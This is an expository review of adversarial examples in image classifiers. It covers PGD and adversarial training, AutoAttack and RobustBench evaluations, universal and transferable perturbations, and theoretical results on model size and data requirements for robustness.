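# Whether adversarial training and model scale remove universal and transferable vulnerabilities

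## Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, classify a photograph of something else as an ostrich. Some of these changes work on thousands of pictures, and some work on models the attacker has never had access to. Researchers have mainly tried to fix this by training models on adversarial examples and by making models larger. They disagree about whether these remedies remove the weakness or only make it harder to exploit. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, though language models have comparable weaknesses.

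According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had already shown in 2004 that spam filters could be evaded this way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the name "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

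### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states the set of changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, this set usually contains every change up to a certain size, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed. Under the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each red, green and blue value in the image, a whole number from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

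Researchers try to keep ε small enough that the correct label cannot change. Without that limit the test is meaningless, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST calls intermediate cases grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand the others.

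### A linear example

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple addition to explain why tiny changes to an input matter. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results into a score. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 inputs. Suppose the weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers with an average magnitude of 0.01.

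To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All 3,072 moves now push the score in one direction:

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the score is the log-odds of the right class, a shift of 0.96 divides the odds by about 2.6. A classifier that was 70% confident in the right answer drops to 47%, and the label flips. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, they typically shift the score by about 0.017, about 55 times less.

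Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks have the same problem because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. However, the sum grows with the number of inputs only if the weights do not shrink as inputs are added, so it is not enough to predict how vulnerable a larger network will be.

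### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In a deep network the attacker cannot simply read the best change off a list of weights. The usual substitute is the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability; its gradient with respect to the input shows which way to nudge each pixel value to raise it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and an attack adjusts the picture to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, moving every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

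1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current picture.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly misleading, since the attacker increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 when they trained on CIFAR-10. To check whether much stronger attacks existed than those PGD found, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged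 that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network and θ its weights, x is a picture with correct label y, S is the set of allowed changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss on each picture. Training is the outer minimum, which chooses the weights that make the average of these highest losses as low as possible. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD on every picture against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked pictures and their correct labels. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update, so the method takes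 several times as much computation as ordinary training.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on one-step attacks, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training, so PGD training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

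### What a robustness score measures

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers instead measure the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack might cause more errors, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no allowed change can alter the label, but these bounds are often well below the true figure.

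Gradient masking can weaken an attack so much that the upper bound is almost useless. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this flaw. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD attack on the standard loss, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

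AutoAttack is a set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling; an attack that looks for the smallest change that puts the picture in another class; and a random search that uses only the model's output scores. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Adversarial training held up much better, with the network of Mądry and colleagues going from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, and that description is about right.

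RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its standard ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It excludes some designs that mainly obstruct standard attacks, such as models with random components. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. The attack therefore succeeded on about 21% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, a share called the attack success rate. A network with ordinary training scored 94.78% and 0%. These scores can fall when someone designs an attack for a particular model. One entry's accuracy under attack dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% after testers added attacks built on the model it was derived from.

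*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the benchmark, reporting that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at 8/255, so few would succeed in practice. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods by taking them into account. The more serious limitation, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge, is that resisting small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

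### How attacks generalise

Attacks can extend beyond a single image, a single model or a single norm, which makes them a broader threat than an attack limited to one of each.

An adversarial perturbation can be universal, meaning that one fixed change causes errors on many pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such changes exist and gave a procedure for finding them. It starts with a change v of zero and goes through a set of pictures. Whenever v fails to alter a picture's label, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to v, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. It repeats these passes until v alters enough labels. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gave a later method, which applies gradient steps to one shared change and caps each picture's loss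 so that a single badly misclassified picture cannot dominate the search.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to compute universal perturbations with a budget of 10 out of 255. These changed the labels of 78% to 94% of pictures not used in the computation, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of labels on one network. On another, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random one of equal ℓ2 size changed 10%. The researchers explain that the shortest direction out of a picture's class differs between pictures, but these directions largely lie in a small shared subspace. A random perturbation drawn from that subspace changed nearly 38% of labels.

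A universal attacker must choose one δ before seeing the pictures, so the maximum in the formula moves outside the average. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, show that the resulting risk can never exceed the risk from attacks tailored to each picture, since the tailored attacker can use the same δ every time. Adversarial training makes universal perturbations considerably less effective, at least on small images.

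Attacks can also generalise across models, which is called transfer. The attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model they control and uses it against a separate target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Perturbations built for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the other, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Universal perturbations can transfer too. One built for the network VGG-19 changed more than half the predicted labels on each of five other networks. An attacker can therefore prepare such a perturbation without having the victim's picture or model.

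The min-max formula covers only changes in the set S. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes may also encounter rotations, colour shifts or a larger ε, which are called unseen threat models because they were absent from its training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after the attack exceeded that value.

### What "scale" and "removed" can mean

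Scale can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), the amount of training data, the computation spent on training, or the computation spent on each answer. These are hard to separate. Three networks on RobustBench from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* all trained with 100 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracy rises with size from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%, but the larger networks also needed more computation per training step. Data can matter as much as size. A single architecture in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* scores 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. RobustBench provides little evidence about the effect of extra computation per answer, because its rules exclude many of the designs that use it, such as classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of the input.

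"Removed" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that attacks succeed less often when the attacker has the same ε and the same amount of computation. By this standard, the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.04% to 73.71% since Mądry and colleagues is real progress, even though about a fifth of the attacks still work.

Greater robustness may mean that each successful attack requires more computation, more queries to the model or a larger change to the input. Cryptographers accept security that relies on attackers having limited computing power, and Mądry and colleagues drew this comparison when they proposed judging models against such attackers. A model might resist every attack of a hundred steps but fail against most attacks of ten thousand, and tests limited to a hundred steps would not reveal this.

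Removing a vulnerability may also mean that no successful attack exists within the threat model. Showing this requires a proof, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one. One certified network on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24% of test pictures, and the best known attack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered pictures. For universal perturbations, this standard also needs a threshold for how many labels may change, because some pictures are so close to a class boundary that almost any fixed change, including random noise, will alter a few labels.

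## What theory says about adversarial training and model size

For adversarial training, it is simple to prove that a network that resists attacks tailored to each picture also resists any single change applied to all of them, as long as the change stays within the same size limit. For model size, theory shows only that, under certain assumptions, a network that is too small cannot fit noisy training data smoothly. A large enough network may still fail to do so.

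### Per-input robustness and universal perturbations

Mummadi and colleagues compare three averages of the loss for a network f with fixed weights. In the notation of the min-max formula, with S as the set of allowed changes:

- expected risk: R_exp = E[ L(f(x), y) ]
- universal risk: R_uni = max over δ in S of E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ]
- adversarial risk: R_adv = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

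If S includes the option of changing nothing, then R_exp ≤ R_uni ≤ R_adv.

The left-hand inequality holds because the universal attacker can choose δ = 0, which gives exactly the expected risk, and the attacker's best choice gives at least that much risk.

For the right-hand inequality, take any single change u in S. On each picture, u does no more damage than the worst change for that picture:

L(f(x + u), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

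Averaging both sides over all pictures gives E[ L(f(x + u), y) ] ≤ R_adv. The right side does not depend on u, so the inequality also holds for the most damaging u, which gives R_uni ≤ R_adv.

Here is an example with three inputs and two perturbations, u and v. An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

| Input | No change | u | v | Worst case for this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
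| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The expected risk is 0. A universal attacker must pick one column, and the best is u, so the universal risk is 2/3. A tailored attacker uses u on A and B and v on C, which makes the adversarial risk 1. The two risks are equal only if some single change is at least as harmful as any other on every input.

An attacker could also apply one perturbation to every picture in a small group. Mummadi and colleagues show that the risk never rises as the groups double in size, so it lies between the adversarial and the universal risk. They use such groups to train against universal perturbations with little computation.

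Because of this ordering, any proven robust accuracy is also a guarantee against universal perturbations. The certified RobustBench network that is provably robust on 32.24% of test pictures will classify at least that share correctly under every universal perturbation within its budget, including undiscovered ones. Robust accuracy measured by an attack gives no such guarantee, because it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

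The guarantee covers only perturbations in the set S. A model with perfect robustness at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 could still be vulnerable to the original universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which had a budget of 10/255, or to attacks under unseen threat models.

The ordering also guarantees only that the universal risk is no higher than the adversarial risk that training achieves. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gets 56% of test pictures wrong under AutoAttack, so the ordering does not rule out a universal perturbation that causes errors on 56% of them. The ordering also allows a network with a lower adversarial risk to have a higher universal risk. For example, further training could reduce a network's adversarial risk from 90% to 50% while raising its universal risk from 10% to 50%. Mummadi and colleagues did find that the two kinds of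 robustness do not always improve together. They suggest that a tailored attack can both erase and add features, while a universal attack can only add them because the attacker does not know what is in the picture.

Finally, the argument assumes that the attacks used in training come close to the worst allowed change. If they fall short, training may lower a number that underestimates the true adversarial risk, and possibly the universal risk too. One-step scores would not have supported a valid guarantee for the networks that had no resistance to PGD after one-step training.

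### Curved decision boundaries

The ordering does not explain why ordinary networks have small universal perturbations at all. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a network gives two classes equal scores.

The analysis first assumes that the boundaries are nearly flat close to each picture. The shortest way out of a picture's class is then a step at right angles to the boundary. Suppose this step has length 1 and the steps for different pictures lie mostly in a shared subspace of m dimensions. Then a single change of length about √m crosses the boundary for most pictures, although the attacker may have to add it to some pictures and subtract it from others. Random noise needs a length of about √d, where d is the number of input values per picture. For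 a linear classifier with ten classes, m is only 9. In deep networks m is much larger, and the flat model predicts universal perturbations considerably longer than the ones researchers find.

Curvature accounts for the difference. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who moves parallel to it never reaches it. If it bends around the picture like the wall of a tunnel, which is positive curvature, moving sideways also leads out. The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions, the same for all pictures, in which the boundary bends around nearly every picture with curvature at least κ in most directions. Then there is a single change of length at most

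κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1) × √(2 ln(2/q) / m)

that alters the label of all but a share q + β of the pictures. Here β is the share of directions in the subspace that may fail the curvature condition, and the shortest step to the boundary again has length 1.

The term κ^(−1/2) covers the sideways distance to the boundary, and the other term allows for directions that point partly away from the nearest stretch of it. With κ = 0.25, m = 100 and q = 0.1, the bound is 2 + 0.98, or about 3. A single change three times as long as the shortest tailored step would then alter at least a fraction 0.9 − β of labels. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values per image, random noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the shortest tailored step.

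To prove the theorem, the researchers draw a change at random from the subspace and show that, for almost any picture, it crosses the boundary with probability at least 1 − q − β. The average share of labels altered across all draws is therefore at least 1 − q − β, so at least one draw must alter that share or more.

The proof also provides a way to construct an attack. The researchers estimated the curved subspace of a small CIFAR-10 network from 100 pictures and drew random changes from it. These changes altered nearly 85% of labels on new pictures, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. The earlier procedure for computing universal perturbations did about as well but needed at least 2,000 pictures. The curved subspaces of two different architectures also overlapped substantially, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer.

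When a whole subspace of perturbations works, training on a fixed collection of them is a weak defence, because other directions in the subspace can still fool the network. The researchers suggested suppressing the shared curvature during training, but this may reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues cite *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) as evidence that the network also needs the vulnerable directions to classify those pictures correctly.

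Curvature alone does not make a network easy to attack. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that vulnerability depends on the distance from a picture to the boundary, which can be large even when the boundary is curved. The theorem expresses every length as a multiple of that distance. If adversarial training doubled the distance for every picture and kept the boundary's shape, the bound on the universal perturbation would also double. The theorem does not show whether adversarial training has this effect, and the researchers tested the theorem on networks with ordinary training.

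### The universal law of robustness

The main theoretical argument for larger models concerns smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If a network's score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore limits the effect of small perturbations.

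Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that perfectly fits n typical data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). A smooth fit would then take roughly one neuron per data point. Each neuron has about d weights, so that comes to about n·d parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for a much wider range of models, including deep networks. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy points in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows, then, up to constants and logarithms,

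Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n·d / p)

A model that fits its training data more closely than the noise allows has partly memorised random errors in the labels. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Many high-dimensional distributions, such as Gaussians, have this property.

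In the proof, the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. By isoperimetry, the output of any fixed function with Lipschitz constant Λ barely varies, so it can hardly be +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The probability that this function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−n·d/Λ²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − n·d/Λ²), which is tiny unless p is at least n·d/Λ².

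CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures (n) with 3,072 inputs each (d), so n·d is about 1.5 × 10^8. If we ignore constants and scale the data to a diameter of about 1, a model with 50,000 parameters that overfits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. This lower bound falls to 12 with a million parameters, 4 with ten million, and 1 with around 150 million. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not avoid the bound, because it applies to the small network however its weights were found.

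These figures probably overstate the requirement, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension" in place of d. In a comparison with real data that they call highly speculative, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST, which gives 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 2 × 10^5 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10^6. The predicted range is fairly close to these model sizes, and much closer than the old rule of one parameter per data point.

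"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model would need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 10^8 to 10^9, and the paper suggests that robust ImageNet models may not have existed simply because networks were too small. I would not put much weight on this, because the paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by the paper's figure of 1.4 × 10^7 images gives 5.6 × 10^8 parameters, which those networks already had.

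### Why enough parameters may not be enough

The law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it rules out small models that fit the data smoothly but doesn't guarantee that large ones will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that when the data points are well separated, about n·d parameters are enough for some smooth fit to exist. Their construction puts a small bump of the right height at each training point and outputs zero everywhere else, so it fits the training data smoothly but is useless on new pictures.

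Standard training may not find a smooth fit either. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* studies two simplified kinds of network. In random-features models, which have a fixed random first layer and train only the last one, standard training gives a non-robust model however many parameters it has. But in a linear approximation of a two-layer network around its starting weights, with a suitable activation function, robustness improves with size at the rate in Bubeck and Sellke's bound.

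The law also relates smoothness to how well a model fits its training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are connected. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by bounding the gap between a model's loss under attack on training data and on new data. Its main bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters, so it does not show that a larger model will be more robust on new pictures.

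The law applies only to models that fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that a trainer could also avoid the requirement by stopping before the model reaches that point. Experiments on adversarial training support the idea, because continued training can lower the loss on attacked training pictures while reducing robustness on new ones.

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the law's isoperimetry assumption and get a weaker bound of √(n/p). Under this bound, some data might need only about n parameters for a smooth fit, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 instead of 150 million. They note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which is more consistent with their bound than with a requirement of n·d parameters, where d is the full pixel count.

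They also prove that any model that fits the noise, whatever its size, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). With enough data, then, no number of parameters can keep the constant small, but the number of data points n must be more than exponential in d. For CIFAR-10 at full dimension, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect there. Even at an effective dimension of 30, it would be only 1.4.

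The assumption about weights matters less in practice. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that violate the law, but those networks have enormous weights. For two-layer networks, Shmalo (2026) proved the original conjecture up to a logarithmic factor, with no limit on the weights, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof covers activation functions made of straight pieces, including the widely used ReLU.

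A more practical objection is that the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, they again find that a classifier needs on the order of n·d parameters to overfit the data and keep this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances. This is better evidence for the value of size than a bound on score functions, although the average distance can be large even when many individual images are very close to the boundary.

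### How much data robust learning needs

More parameters cannot make up for missing information about the classes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using a simple problem with two classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. Each coordinate of θ has a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4).

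A single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. The example gives very little information about any one coordinate, but a classifier can combine the information from all d coordinates. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, a learner needs about ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer, the error is close to 50%, no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, quadrupling d roughly doubles the data needed. The bound applies to every learning algorithm and every model, however large.

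The proof constructs a universal, transferable attack. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, then subtracts it from points in one class and adds it to points in the other. As far as anyone can tell from the data, this moves both classes to the same place, so no classifier can separate them. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and no access to the classifier.

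The attack works when every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε, which is likely when data is scarce. If d = 3,072 and the noise has variance √d, a typical coordinate of the estimate is about 0.13 after one example and 0.80 after a hundred. Once coordinates grow larger than ε, the attacker can no longer cancel them.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar shortage in real data. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially all the training pictures correctly under attack, so it was clearly large enough to be robust on those pictures. On test pictures, it scored about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one.

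The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the problem. In a second model, every input is exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each attacked value back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, and building a similar rounding step into the network sharply reduced the data needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which is a good reason not to read much into robustness results from MNIST alone.

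*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of adversarial robustness to rare perturbations. In one example, learning to resist every allowed perturbation takes far more data than ordinary learning, but tolerating failure on a small share of them removes the need for extra data. This tradeoff works well for random disturbances but is less attractive for security, because an attacker will search for the perturbations that still work.

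*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. It proves that robust learning and ordinary learning need the same worst-case amount of data, up to a constant factor. The bound depends on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed to reach a robust error of at most 1% is proportional to the VC dimension divided by 0.01.

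Both results are correct, and they don't conflict, because Hanneke and Shaeiri consider the hardest data distribution for each hypothesis class, while Schmidt and colleagues consider one that is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Linear classifiers through the origin in d = 3,072 dimensions have a VC dimension of 3,072, so the worst-case bound already allows for hundreds of thousands of examples. An increase from one example to about √d, or 55, is well within that bound.

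Their learner also differs from ordinary adversarial training because it trains a robust classifier on each of many random subsets of the data and lets the classifiers vote. Each subset includes each example with probability 1/2. The exact version uses every possible subset, which is infeasible for 50,000 images. Idealised adversarial training, which picks the single classifier with the lowest error on attacked training data, can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting may work somewhat like making one model larger, but they do not prove the two equivalent.

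Adding data also raises the size requirement in Bubeck and Sellke's law, since n·d grows with n. For the 100 million synthetic images used to train some RobustBench networks, the requirement at full dimension is about 3 × 10^11 parameters. The requirement does not apply to a network that learns the general pattern in the images without memorising their label errors.

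## Experiments with universal perturbations on adversarially trained image classifiers

In experiments on CIFAR-10, universal perturbations cause far fewer errors in adversarially trained networks than attacks tailored to each picture, although in theory they could cause as many. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network in several ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each version classified correctly.

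| Training | No attack | Universal perturbation | 20-step PGD on each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, seven-step PGD | 87.25 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |

A universal perturbation lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 86 percentage points and the PGD-trained network's by only about 1. Tailored attacks still lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 41 points, so resisting universal perturbations is much easier than resisting attacks in general.

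Universal adversarial training, which trains on one shared perturbation, gives the highest accuracy under a universal attack. Its lead over PGD training comes entirely from higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. PGD training loses slightly less accuracy to the attack (1.2 points against 1.7) but takes about four times as much computation. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, using their own code and a similar network. A universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of their PGD-trained network from 86.8% to 86.1%, and that of the ordinary network from 96.2% to 20.2%.

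Training on one-step attacks helps much less. The network trained this way classified 95.2% of pictures correctly under the same one-step attack, compared with 91.4% of unaltered pictures. Since the attack raised accuracy, it was clearly not finding the worst allowed change.

### How universal adversarial training works

Computing a universal perturbation from scratch takes many steps over many pictures, which is too slow to repeat for every training batch. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single perturbation δ throughout training and update it with each batch:

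1. Add the current δ to every picture in the batch.
2. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on these pictures.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to δ, and move each value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value of δ that exceeds ε, and keep δ for the next batch.

The old δ remains useful because the weights change only a little between batches. The method takes twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and δ together, which adds almost no time. However, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 86.1%, compared with 91.8% for the slower method.

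To test a trained network, the researchers search for the perturbation δ that most increases the average loss over a set of pictures. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it has no upper limit. Suppose perturbation u raises the loss to 100 on one picture out of ten and leaves it at 0.1 on the other nine, while perturbation v raises it to 3 on all ten. A loss of 3 means that p is about 5%, so a ten-class network gets all ten pictures wrong. The average loss is 10.09 for u and 3 for v, so the search would select u, even though u makes the network misclassify only one picture.

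The clipped loss min(L, β) solves this by capping each image's contribution at β. With β = 9, the averages become 0.99 for u and 3 for v, so the search selects v. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, a cap of 9 produced a stronger attack than no cap.

Shafahi and colleagues also applied universal training to the full ImageNet dataset, with a budget of 10/255. A universal perturbation reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained AlexNet, an early image network, from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, AlexNet scored 49.5% on unaltered images and 42.0% under attack. ResNet-101, a much deeper network, scored 74.43% under attack after universal training, compared with 7.23% after ordinary training. They could not compare these results with PGD training because no ImageNet model at the time could resist tailored attacks of that size.

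### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues instead modified PGD training by splitting each batch into groups, called heaps, and computing one perturbation per heap. A batch of 128 pictures with heaps of 64 therefore needs only two perturbations. PGD finds each one by raising the average loss over its heap, again with a cap on the loss. The cap is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 20%.

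If R_heap(s) is the risk with heaps of s pictures and d is the batch size, then

R_adv = R_heap(1) ≥ R_heap(2) ≥ R_heap(4) ≥ … ≥ R_heap(d) ≥ R_uni

Each inequality holds because the perturbation chosen for a larger heap could always be applied to both of the smaller heaps that form it. If PGD comes close to the worst perturbation for each heap, shared training therefore lowers a tighter upper bound on the universal risk than standard adversarial training does, with the same amount of computation.

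The researchers measured robustness as the smallest budget at which one perturbation makes a network misclassify 75% of images. For a small residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, that budget was 14.9 out of 255. Shared training with heaps of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and to 44.1 when accuracy fell from 93.25% to about 90%. Standard adversarial training gave budgets only about 5 lower at the same accuracy.

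Both methods beat two earlier defences that train on stored collections of universal perturbations, as one would expect if many directions outside those collections can also fool the network. The earlier defences took over 3,000 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 189 seconds for shared training.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, shared training raised the budget from 8.4 to 15.0 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 with a drop in accuracy from 77.6% to 72.7%. The advantage over standard adversarial training was again small. One network with standard adversarial training reached 23.9 at 71.8% accuracy.

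These budgets are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation that works. The search also seems to be noisy, so differences of a few units mean little. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks, raising the training budget from 18 to 22 and then 26 changed the measured budget from 55.8 to 93.3 and then 63.8.

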